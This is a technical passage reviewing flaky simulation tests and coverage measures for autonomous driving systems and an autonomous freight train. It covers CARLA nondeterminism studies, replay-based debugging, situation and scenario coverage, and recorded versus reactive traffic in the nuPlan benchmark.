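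CARLA's own pedestrians can also make runs of the same test differ. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that pedestrians that choose their own routes move at random even if the tester fixes the seed. CARLA also can't place a new pedestrian where another is standing, so a test that specifies 50 pedestrians may run with fewer, and by default CARLA doesn't record how many it placed. A coverage collector that reads the number from the test description would then record more pedestrians than were present.

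### How many repeats are enough

Chance and colleagues decided on 1,000 repeats after an early trial in which 997 of 1,000 runs agreed to within $10^{-13}$ cm and the other three were off by more than 10 cm. If a share $p$ of all runs deviates, the probability that $n$ repeats include none of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.003$, the probability of missing the problem is 74% after 100 repeats and 5% after 1,000. A tester needs 1,533 repeats to reduce it to 1%. Hierons uses the same form of calculation for systems that respond at random, but here the randomness comes from the test environment.

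Even these figures are optimistic, because three runs are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06% and 0.9%. At the lower end, 1,000 repeats would miss the problem more than half the time.

The standard deviation also detects rare outliers poorly. If a share $p$ of the runs lies a distance $D$ from all the others, the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If three runs in 1,000 stray by 10 cm, the standard deviation is 0.55 cm, within the tolerance of 1 cm. Chance and colleagues report the largest standard deviation over all moments and road users so that averaging will not hide a bad run, but each standard deviation already averages over the runs. A tester who worries about single bad runs should also check the greatest distance between any run and the mean.

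Repeats on this scale take a long time. The CARLA scenarios that Foster and colleagues collected took about 13 minutes on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate only a few minutes of driving. At 13 minutes per run, 1,000 repeats of one scenario occupy a computer for nine days. Running several copies at once is faster but increases the load on the computer, which is one reason CARLA's runs differ.

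Foster and colleagues instead test claims about averages, which don't require identical runs. One such claim is that the model of the car should have no effect on how many traffic offences it commits. The tester draws a diagram of which variables may influence which, and a statistical method uses it to separate the effect in question from the others. This works on data from existing runs with varying settings, so the team doesn't have to repeat one setting many times. The answer depends on the diagram being right, and it describes a tendency rather than a particular crash.

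### Flaky scenarios with a complete driving system

A drift of a few centimetres may not matter if the verdict stays the same. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) checked whether it does, using TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data. They cut the 25 long routes of a popular CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each ten times. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the car's record of offences differed between runs.

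At a four-way stop, the car met a red car, and the ten runs produced four different outcomes. In some runs the car got through safely, and in others it hit the red car. Sometimes neither car moved, and the test ended with an offence for a blocked vehicle. Sometimes the car tried to force its way out of such a deadlock and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The team suspects that slight differences in the vehicles' positions caused the different outcomes, much as in the pedestrian example.

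In the most variable scenario, the differences came from a fault in CARLA's collision sensor. The car drove through a street barrier in every run and its behaviour looked the same each time, but the sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. Rerunning the scenario would show that the results disagreed, but somebody had to watch the recordings to find out that the car's driving didn't cause the disagreement.

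In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin moved to a newer version of CARLA, a newer version of the driving network and 220 short routes of about 150 m, each built around one dangerous event. This time 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky. The routes and the driving system changed along with CARLA, so the rise is not evidence that CARLA has become worse.

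The team counted a scenario as flaky whenever the number of offences of any type differed between runs. The 43.6% therefore includes scenarios where the car fails every time, for example by colliding once in one run and twice in the next. The share of scenarios that sometimes pass and sometimes fail is probably lower. But the team could also have missed some flaky scenarios, because one that goes wrong in one run out of 20 will look stable in ten runs about 60% of the time.

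One of the flakiest scenarios shows how reacting traffic contributes to inconsistent results. The car is in the middle lane of a motorway, and a vehicle on its right is due to cut in. In one run, the vehicle accelerates past the car before cutting in, which leads to a severe collision, and the car fails to finish the route. In another, the vehicle cuts in while still behind the car, and the car recovers from a gentler collision and finishes the route. Since both runs include a collision, ending them at the first impact, as Chance and colleagues advise, would have removed much of the difference between their results.

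The team also checked when two runs of the same scenario first differ. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor readings. The team concludes that most of the differences start when CARLA sets up the scene. A fault in the set-up should be easier to repair than one spread through the physics. But the first difference may not be the one that matters. Even a tiny change in a camera picture counts as a difference, and in 124 of the scenarios the runs diverged without any change in the record of offences.

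A low score on the team's similarity measure is less alarming than it sounds. The measure compares two runs reading by reading and action by action, then multiplies the results together. In CARLA, it fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. By then it was the product of 480 factors, so an average similarity of 99.5% per factor would be enough to bring it down to 9%.

The same study ran 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and only three were flaky. The scenarios were simpler, with no pedestrians, and a different program drove the car, so the comparison is weak evidence about which simulator is better. But it shows that a simulator can move other cars around the system under test and give nearly the same verdicts every time. In the earlier study, MetaDrive's results also varied at first, because it didn't start properly when several scenarios ran one after another. Once the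 team explicitly restarted the environment before each run, all 200 scenarios gave identical results.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest that teams starting a new set of experiments run at least 30 scenarios at least ten times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. If ten runs of one scenario produce seven different outcomes, they advise continuing to at least 14 runs. This is a sensible way to find out whether a simulator has a serious problem, but as the arithmetic above shows, it can't establish that a given scenario is free of one.

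### Searching for failures with unreliable verdicts

Unreliable verdicts cause more problems when a program uses them to decide what to test next. Many test generators run scenarios, score how close each came to a crash, and vary the most dangerous ones. If each score comes from a single run, the program tends to select scenarios that came close to a crash by chance. For example, if 200 scenarios each lead to a collision in 5% of runs, running each once will produce about ten collisions, and rerunning those ten scenarios will reproduce fewer than one on average.

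Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this effect in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using two open-source simulators and five test set-ups. They found that flaky tests are common and can significantly change the results of such searches. According to Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, the share of affected tests ranged from 4% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the kind of flakiness Amini and colleagues counted. A single percentage for driving simulators would therefore mean very little. Rerunning the tests changed the number of failures as well as the scores.

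Using more than one simulator can guard a search for failures against results that are specific to one simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) run every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favour roads on which the car leaves its lane in both. They give the example of a 70 m road with three curves, where the same lane-keeping system stays in its lane in one simulator but leaves it in two others. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three of the simulators they used. Of the failures their method found, 70% were valid, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searched in two simulators separately and merged the results afterwards, and 47% for searches in one simulator.

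Comparing two simulators can reveal modelling errors as well as flakiness. A simulator can give identical results on every run and still have the wrong tyre friction, which a second simulator with different physics may expose. However, two simulators can share a simplification and agree on a wrong result, and a failure that appears in only one of them may be real if that simulator is the more accurate. The tests also used only empty roads, which have the same curves in every simulator. With reacting traffic, the car would soon face different situations in the two simulators, and disagreements would be harder to interpret.

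To save time, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will give the same verdict on a scenario. If the classifier predicts agreement, the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the slow one. Across three driving scenarios, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as searching in that simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs.

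One of the three is an emergency-braking test in CARLA with a pedestrian who reacts to the car. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. The method assumes that each simulator always gives the same result for a scenario, but the flakiness studies show that CARLA often gives different results when a scenario is repeated. Some of what the classifier learns as differences between the simulators may therefore be variation between CARLA runs, particularly near the distances at which the car only just stops.

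### Debugging a failure that does not recur

When a simulated test ends in a crash, a developer wants to reproduce it. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, measured how often this works with Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They used eight published test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision, and then reran each of these nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine.

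These figures imply that some failures recur much more reliably than others. Most of the collisions came back in all nine reruns, whereas only around 32% would have done so if each had the same probability of recurring, about 88%. The other 187 were unreliable, with between half and two thirds of them coming back in each rerun. In the team's example, the car turned left from a lane meant for going straight on and cut off a waiting vehicle, but in 16 of 20 runs it queued behind that vehicle and nothing happened.

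Here the variation arises largely inside the system under test. Apollo's modules run at their own pace and exchange messages. The planning module, which decides where the car should drive, always gives the same output for the same input. But its input is whichever messages have arrived when it starts, so small delays change that input.

Huai and colleagues use this to make failures repeatable. Their tool records the messages during the original run without altering the modules, then reconstructs the planner's input at each decision. The planner must have started after its trigger message and before it published its plan, so the input can only include messages sent before publication, and recent messages are more likely than old ones. The tool feeds the reconstructed input to the planner and compares the new plan with the recorded one. Around 97% of some 231,000 plans matched exactly, whereas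 an ordinary rerun of the scenarios reproduced about 0.5%. For all 658 collisions, the replay reproduced the faulty plan every time. It also cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

As with any saved trace, including recorded traffic in driving tests, the recorded messages may no longer fit once somebody changes the planner. Huai and colleagues treat the failure as gone when the planner no longer produces the faulty plan, but the new plan could lead to a different collision. To check, the developer has to go back to the full simulation and accept that its results can vary between runs.

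Replay can also begin one stage later, with the commands to the motors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a tool for simulated robot arms that records these commands before every physics step. It then rebuilds the scene from its seed in a fresh process and applies the recording without running the robot's control program. All 96 failures in one benchmark replayed exactly, over 2.42 million steps. The tool also has to restore the gripper. In a task of stacking three bowls, all 12 failures came out the same when it did this, but only seven when it didn't. Such a replay lets an engineer examine whether the simulated physics caused the failure, but it doesn't show what the robot would decide if its control program ran again.

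A developer with a long recording still has to find the few events that mattered. Delta debugging is an established way to do this. A program removes part of the test input, runs what is left, keeps the shorter version if it still fails, and repeats until it can't remove anything more. The method becomes unreliable when the same input fails in some runs but not others. Suppose a failure occurs in 60% of runs and the input contains ten irrelevant events. If the program tries to remove each event once and runs each shortened input only once, the probability that it removes all ten is 0.6%.

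Valle and colleagues replace the single run with repeated runs and compare the results statistically with the original failure. Because this requires many more runs, their faster versions try several reductions with little evidence, check the result thoroughly later, and return to an earlier version if the failure has disappeared. They tried the method on an industrial lift controller, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm run by a large neural network, each of which varies between runs for a different reason.

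The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts of the run in which chance could intervene before the critical moment. In the pedestrian illustration, reducing the number of sensitive decisions from 50 to five lowers the probability that a run diverges somewhere from 59% to about 9%. Tests with reactive agents are harder to shorten than scripted tests, in which later events stay in place when an early one is removed. With reactive agents, removing an early event can change everything they do afterwards, including whether they ever create the dangerous encounter.

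## An autonomous freight train: counting coverage when steps are chosen during the test

When test agents change the course of a run, they also change what the run covers, so a tester can't count coverage from the test description alone. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska propose a way to count coverage for an autonomous freight train. A train is an easier case than a car, because rails limit where it can go and the signalling system keeps other trains out of its way.

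This position paper contributes an argument about which items to count, but no experiment. The researchers generated tests for one software module and left trying out the system-level method to future work.

### The controller and its 600 tests

Every tenth of a second, the controller commands the engine to accelerate, brake or coast. The train moves only when it has a movement authority, which is permission from a radio centre to travel to a given point on the track. The train may reach 22 m/s, but slows to 8 m/s when its position readings become unreliable, and it brakes for obstacles. At the end of its authority it stops and waits for a new one.

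Position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the controller treats many of them alike. Eder, Huang and Peleska therefore combine the true-or-false conditions in the controller's model and discard the contradictory combinations. This leaves 28 input classes. One class contains every input with the power off. Another contains the inputs where the train is going too fast, far from its destination, with reliable position readings and no obstacle. The model then reduces to a finite state machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states.

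An established algorithm, the H-method, generates about 600 tests from this machine, each with at most four steps. A test uses up to two steps to reach a state, one to apply an input, and one to check which state the machine is now in. Trying every sequence of four inputs would take $28^4 = 614{,}656$ tests.

The 600 tests form a complete test suite, meaning that every correct implementation passes all of them and every faulty one fails at least one. This holds if the code has no more states than the model and uses the same conditions to choose between branches. Petrenko and Yevtushenko also needed a limit on the number of states, but a tester who can't see the code has to assume one. Here engineers can check both assumptions by analysing the source code, which developers of safety-critical systems have to make available anyway. If both hold, a module that passes every test is logically correct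 with respect to its model. The tests don't show that it works on the train's own computer, with real sensors and brakes.

### Why the short tests do not add up to a journey

The paper gives this example of a test from the suite.

| Step | What the controller receives | Expected command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train standing still, far from the end of its authority | accelerate |
| 2 | Train moving, already at the end of its authority | brake |
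| 3 | Train standing still, far from the end of its authority | accelerate |
| 4 | Train moving at 1 m/s, far from the end of its authority | accelerate |

A module test can feed these values straight into the software, but a real train can't get from step 1 to step 2 in a tenth of a second. The jump would occur only if the position readings were badly wrong. The model includes such "robustness transitions" so that the controller can handle bad data, but they hardly ever occur on a normal journey. Step 3 could result from another jump in the position readings or from the radio centre extending the train's authority. Only the extension belongs in a realistic journey, but the input classes don't distinguish the two because both increase the calculated distance to the destination.

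Step 3 also requires the train to be stationary. The train brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 22 seconds to stop from full speed but only 8 seconds from 8 m/s. Anyone scripting the test in advance would have to guess how long to wait. In a test on the real train, the testbench must observe that the train has stopped before it extends the authority, much as the traffic-light tester kept a car waiting until the light turned green.

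Joining several of these tests would not produce a journey either, because each one begins by switching on the controller, and the example ends with the train still accelerating. The algorithm searches for the shortest path to each state, which often includes a robustness transition. A useful system test follows a longer path, from departure to a proper stop at the destination.

### A scenario tree that grows during testing

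For these longer tests, the paper introduces a scenario tree. Each node represents a phase of the journey, such as waiting for authority or driving at reduced speed, and includes the physical laws that determine how position and speed change during that phase. Each edge is labelled with the condition for entering the next phase and the command the controller should then give. A complete journey is a path from the root, where the power is off, to a leaf, where the train has stopped and is waiting for its next authority. A program can derive part of the tree from the module's model, but experts still have to identify which robustness sequences to leave out and in which states a journey can sensibly end.

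The testbench then tests online, calculating each input during the run and checking each response immediately. Eder, Huang and Peleska expect potentially millions of system tests, so generating them all beforehand might take too long. Several agents run journeys in parallel, some in cloud simulations and others on the real train. A coordinating agent starts with only as many paths as there are agents. It monitors which transitions of the module's model the runs have exercised and adds paths that lead to the remaining ones. On the real train, agents also have to interfere with the equipment, for example by corrupting position readings or driving a remote-controlled vehicle onto the track.

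### What the real train must cover

Tests on the real train are slow and expensive, so the paper gives a criterion for how many are enough. System tests on the target, meaning the original hardware in its operational environment, should cover the normal-behaviour transitions of the models used for module testing. Eder, Huang and Peleska suggest exempting robustness transitions, which are easier to test in the module alone, and letting the required degree of coverage depend on how critical the system is.

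The complete suite justifies this criterion because it has already established that the software conforms to the model. So once every normal transition of the model has occurred on the train, every relevant transition of the software has also run on the real hardware.

This gives the tester a finite list, and the coordinating agent can always tell which items haven't been covered. But the list describes the controller and leaves out most of its environment. The transition into braking for an obstacle counts as covered after one run, whether the train was travelling at 2 m/s or 22 m/s and whether the rails were dry or icy. According to the paper, system tests should also cover every requirement, and a run doesn't count towards a requirement whose precondition never arose.

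Eder, Huang and Peleska exclude systems that are too complex to model in full and systems that rely on neural networks, and self-driving cars usually fall into both groups.

### Crediting a tree with four leaves

An invented test of the train shows why coverage becomes harder to count without such a list. One minute after departure, the testbench puts an obstacle on the track, 400 m ahead if the train is going faster than 15 m/s and 150 m ahead otherwise. Once the train has stopped, the testbench removes the obstacle and waits half a minute. If the train is then going faster than 15 m/s, the testbench makes the position readings unreliable, and otherwise it extends the authority. The two speed checks give the strategy four possible endings.

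| Leaf | Speed before the obstacle | Speed after the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A | fast | fast |
| B | fast | slow |
| C | slow | fast |
| D | slow | slow |

Suppose the controller always drives fast when allowed, so the run ends in A. The developers then add a rule that the train must drive slowly for a minute after any obstacle, and the same strategy now ends in B.

A tester who counts coverage from the plan can claim all four leaves for both versions before either has moved, but the observed trace covers only one of the four for each version. Repeating the run adds no coverage if the controller and its surroundings behave identically every time.

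If they vary, the tester can take the union of the leaves reached over many runs. Suppose poor satellite reception gives the old version a 10% chance of driving slowly on each stretch, independently of the other stretches. It then reaches A in 81% of runs, B and C in 9% each, and D in 1%. Ten runs cover 2.3 leaves on average, and 100 runs cover 3.6. The tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing D.

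Stoelinga and Timmer (2009), in *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, distinguish potential coverage, which counts the faults a test could detect, from actual coverage, which depends on what happened when the test ran. They also give only partial credit for a single visit, since a system that varies may respond correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that the system can respond wrongly at some point. Let $f$ be the probability that such a fault shows up in any one observation. After $n$ correct responses, the credit for that point is

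$$1 - \frac{(1-f)^n}{1-p+p(1-f)^n}.$$

Their example is a drinks machine that may answer a 20-cent coin with either tea or coffee. With $p = 0.05$ and $f = 0.4$, one correct response gives 39% of the credit, two give 63% and five give 92%. If a fault always shows, $f$ is 1 and a single visit gives full credit. In *Evaluating and predicting actual test coverage*, Timmer (2008) shows that a tester can also predict actual coverage before the runs, using the probabilities of the system's outputs. Such predictions are a compromise between crediting the plan and waiting for the trace. Stoelinga and Timmer admit that the output probabilities may be hard to estimate, and they had not yet tried the method on a real system.

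*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) requires of any test method that two sets of tests with the same coverage give roughly the same score. This requirement helps to choose between the ways of counting coverage. Planned coverage fails it badly, because two teams can both claim four leaves out of four when one has reached only A and the other only D. If the controller mishandles D, only the second team will find out. Observed coverage also fails if the teams report only "one out of four", so they should report which leaves they reached as well as how many. Equal figures support equal conclusions only when both teams have reached all four leaves and the controller behaves much the same throughout each leaf.

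### When old credit lapses

A coverage database that merges the two versions of the controller will show A and B as covered, although neither version has reached both. A claim about the new version should rest only on evidence about that version. The old run is still useful for planning, because it shows how a controller can get to A.

If the system is deterministic and the test strategy and simulator have not changed, a tester can sometimes renew old coverage credit without a new reactive run. The tester feeds the recorded inputs of the old run to the new version. If every output matches the recording, the strategy would have produced the same inputs in a live run, so the old trace is also a trace of the new version and its credit remains valid. If an output differs, the credit is lost from that step onwards, and the tester needs a new reactive run to find out how the test continues.

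The new rule in the example also makes A and C unreachable, since the train always drives slowly after an obstacle. The new version can therefore cover at most two of the four leaves. Engineers who know the rule can remove A and C from the list, but a tester who sees only the runs can't tell whether a leaf is unreachable or just hasn't come up yet.

### Situation coverage and scenario coverage

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, propose counting what happens around the system. Situation coverage is the share of a declared set of situations that the system has faced in tests. In their example, the roads at a junction can leave in any of four compass directions, which gives $2^4-1 = 15$ junction shapes. A self-driving car has to interact with each of four road users (a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian) at each shape, so there are 60 situations to test.

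Alexander and colleagues also distinguish coverage assessed before a run from coverage assessed during it. Before the run, the combination of a lorry and a crossroads counts as covered if both are on the same map, but during the run it counts only when the car meets the lorry at the crossroads. They consider the second method more powerful but harder to satisfy, because the tester has to predict what will happen. For reactive tests, it is the only one that measures what the system went through.

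The total of 60 boxes assumes that track can run in only four directions. Alexander and colleagues say that real use would need at least eight, possibly 16, to represent sharp bends. Eight directions give 255 junction shapes and 1,020 boxes, and 16 give 262,140 boxes. The same 60 good runs would then amount to 100%, 6% or 0.02% coverage, depending only on how many directions the team uses. Even the version with 16 directions omits the direction from which the lorry arrives, which might be what exposes a fault.

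A scenario also describes change over time. Franco-Vivo adopts a definition of it as the development between several scenes, such as a vehicle changing lanes. Scenario coverage is the share of a declared set of scenarios that the tests have exercised. Alexander and colleagues object that teams tend to explore a small set of scenarios narrowly, whereas the interesting behaviour often begins when the robot leaves the expected course. Reactive agents deliberately take tests off that course, and the events that follow may not be in any declared set.

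Definitions of the denominator vary accordingly. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides five parameters, including the speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian, into bins and measures how many bins the scenarios fill. This gives a definite percentage, but if the pedestrian reacts to the car, some values will differ from the planned ones. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, avoid that problem by using a program to classify drives after they are recorded. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage relative to all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the places where a system will operate. People would like to know this coverage, but nobody can list all those conditions, behaviours and hazards.

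Reactions make the list grow quickly. If the surroundings can respond in three ways at each of ten points in a run, the list has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ courses. Some of these will be impossible, and a learned agent may respond in a fourth way that nobody foresaw, so the tester doesn't know whether the true denominator for coverage is smaller or larger than 59,049.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that simple and relevant coverage criteria cannot be defined for autonomous vehicles, and criticizes manufacturers for often citing simulated miles instead. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), most researchers respond by testing only critical scenarios. Li and colleagues take this furthest by calculating the hardest configurations that a car could still handle safely. They argue that a car that passes these will also pass the easier ones. This greatly shortens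 the list of scenarios to test, but it assumes that the autopilot is rational enough for success in a hard case to imply success in an easy one, which might not be true of a neural network.

### Counting the ways to trigger a traffic rule

A tester can keep the denominator finite by counting only the ways one requirement's precondition can arise. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic rules written in temporal logic. One rule applies when the car begins to follow another vehicle too closely, meaning it is behind that vehicle, in the same lane and too near. Just beforehand, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which gives $2^3-1 = 7$ combinations. Only four are physically possible, because every false condition must become true within one simulation step of 0.05 seconds.

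STADA sets up a scene for each way the rule can apply. The other vehicles then slow down when they are ahead of the tested car and speed up when they are behind it, to stay near enough for the rule to apply. Saha and colleagues count a way as covered only if the trace satisfies it. In CARLA, with two neural networks as the driving systems, their tests covered 12 of 15 feasible ways (80%). The best baseline, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, covered five (33%). STADA passed five after about a dozen simulations, while the baseline used 80.

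One of the remaining three ways required two vehicles to reach a junction in exactly the same simulation step, which never happened. When Saha and colleagues relaxed the rule so that both vehicles only had to be there at some later moment, the tests covered it, and this relaxed version is one of the 15. Another required the car to overtake in the opposing lane, which neither driving system would do. No choice by the testbench can cover that item, although it might be easy to cover with a driving system more willing to overtake. The achievable total therefore depends on the system under test as well as on the rule and the physics. The same 12 successes would be 57% if the denominator were all 21 logical possibilities.

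### Requested, realised and valid

Some newer simulators use neural networks to generate the surroundings while the car drives, so a tester who requests a rainy night with a pedestrian may get a dry afternoon without one. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore records separately what the tester requested, what occurred in the run, and what is valid evidence. It also counts evidence separately for each planner.

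They made 360 requests in the simulator DriveArena, using two planners, two durations and six descriptions of the surroundings. Of these, 304 produced a full run and 56 only a partial one. For runs of 7.5 seconds, one planner completed 72 of 90 requests, while the other completed 58 and never responded under one set of conditions. Counting every requested run as completed would have hidden the shortfall and the difference between planners. The figures measure how often the whole chain of programs worked, not which planner drives more safely.

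Tracking which failures are valid matters even more. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from another simulator, 690 were artefacts, such as emergency stops caused by a broken connection in the map. When Cui and colleagues chose 100 events for coverage alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their own selection rule produced 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with only slightly lower coverage. That rule penalises events already labelled as artefacts, so this result mostly shows that the accounting works once the labels are right. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. The disagreement was mainly over which failures were duplicates, and the artefacts were identified without error.

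Cui and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing every possible outcome. The tester stops when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new types of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise, artefacts are rare, and no required item is missing. This is practical, but a flat coverage curve can be misleading. In the train example, after the runs have reached A, B and C, there is a 61% chance that the next 50 will all miss D. The check for required items helps only if somebody has listed D. The curve may also be flat because the agents keep repeating themselves, as the goal-seeking pedestrians tended to do.

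### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, expected situation coverage to help most with faults that are hard to find. In earlier experiments, the faults planted in a simulated car's vision and emergency braking were rather crude. One, for example, let the car react only to vehicles within 1 m. Proma and Alexander planted milder versions, raising that limit to 1.5 m, and compared random tests with tests that filled gaps in situation coverage. The random tests still revealed more failures.

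This result is disappointing for situation coverage, but it concerns only one version of the measure. The generator counted how often it had selected each weather condition and junction layout before a run, so it measured coverage of the planned situations. Coverage of what happens during the runs might be a better guide to faults.

In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes replacing the list of situations with a list of faults planted in the messages between the car's software modules. One fault might delete an obstacle from the vision module's output between the second and third seconds of a run. If the fault changes the steering or throttle but not the safety outcome, the test has "weakly killed" it. If the fault makes the car break a safety rule it would otherwise have kept, the test has "strongly killed" it. Shin would call a set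 of tests adequate when it strongly kills every fault that some test has at least weakly killed.

An advantage of this measure is that a surviving fault points to a specific gap in the tests. But Shin's is a vision paper with no experiment, and the denominator is still uncertain because some faults may change the steering slightly in every scenario without ever being able to cause an accident, so no test could strongly kill them. Shin also warns that variation between runs makes it harder to tell whether a test has killed a fault. In CARLA, a simple comparison of two runs could easily attribute to the planted fault a difference that the simulator produced by itself.

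## Recorded and reacting traffic in self-driving benchmarks

Researchers also test driving programs to rank them, and a ranking seems to require giving every program the same test. Many benchmarks therefore start from recordings of real traffic. The simulator puts the program in the place of the human driver. When the program drives differently from the human, the simulator can either replay the other cars' recorded movements exactly or let those cars react.

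The nuPlan benchmark uses both recorded and reacting traffic. It contains about 1,300 hours of human driving, from which the simulator takes 15-second scenes. It tests only the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. The planner doesn't process camera images, because the simulator supplies the location of everything in the scene. In each scene, the planner gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance in time from other road users. The score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

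### Cars that follow a recording

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 19 m behind the tested car and both are travelling at 10 m/s. The human in the recording kept going, but the planner brakes gently, at 2 m/s². After $t$ seconds the gap has shrunk by $t^2$ metres, so the replayed car hits the tested car after about 4.4 s. A real driver behind would have had 44 m to stop, which requires braking at only 1.1 m/s².

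*NuPlan* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, names cars "naively colliding" with the tested car as the main problem with replay. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running four planners in reconstructed street scenes, once with replayed cars and once with the same cars reacting. Among 656 pairs of runs, 195 replay runs and 9 reactive runs had a collision that was not the planner's fault. Of these replay collisions, 98% were rear-end, and only 6% followed braking harder than 4 m/s².

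Ignoring such collisions in the score, as nuPlan does, fixes only part of the problem, because a run that ends in a rear-end collision gives no evidence about how the planner would have handled the rest of the scene. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reacting traffic. According to the paper's abstract, this means that replay under-counts them, but a difference of that size could be chance. The four planners ranked in the same order under both kinds of traffic, though planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate.

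Replay can also make a test too easy. If the planner drives more slowly than the human did, a car that the human had to avoid may be gone before the planner arrives, as with the scripted pedestrian and the cautious car in the 50 m crossing example.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre line of their lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets their speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration as

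$$a - a\,(v/v_0)^4 - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad \text{where } s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's preferred speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ how fast the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in a time $T$, and an extra margin when the gap is closing. The maximum acceleration is $a$, comfortable braking is $b$, and 4 is the usual exponent for the speed term.

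Take the car from the example above and let the model replace the recording one second after the planner starts to brake. The tested car is then doing 8 m/s and the gap is 18 m. With $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $a = 1$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s², $s_0 = 2$ m and $T = 1.5$ s, the desired gap is

$$s^* = 2 + 15 + \frac{10 \times 2}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 24.1 \text{ m},$$

and the acceleration is $1 - 0.20 - 1.79 = -0.99$ m/s². After one simulation step of 0.1 s, the car's speed has dropped from 10 to 9.9 m/s. The simulator then repeats the calculation with the new gap and speeds, and the car brakes harder if the gap is still too small.

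This works for a queue of cars in one lane, which is what the model was designed for. It does not work well for lane changes, because each car responds only to the vehicle ahead of it in its own lane. Suppose the tested car changes lanes 5 m in front of another car, with both travelling at 10 m/s. The other car does not respond until the tested car is in its lane, and the formula then gives a braking rate of 10.8 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

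Even nuPlan's reactive mode replays the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, explains that this is because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

### Learned traffic in nuPlan

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe replayed cars as far too aggressive and IDM cars as too accommodating. Models trained on recordings might behave more like real drivers. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, put one such model, SMART, into nuPlan and compared 13 planners and the recorded human drive.

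SMART works much like a language model. It predicts every vehicle's next movement from the map and the last second of traffic, using a fixed vocabulary of 1,024 half-second movements. Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. During a test, it makes new predictions every half second from the current scene, including whatever the tested car has just done. The team always used the most probable movement so that a rerun gives the same traffic.

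These are some of the scores on Val14, a standard set of about 1,100 scenes. The replay scores come from earlier publications.

| Planner | Method | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | imitation and rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
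| IDM as a planner | rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Recorded human drive | none | 94 | 80 | 76 |

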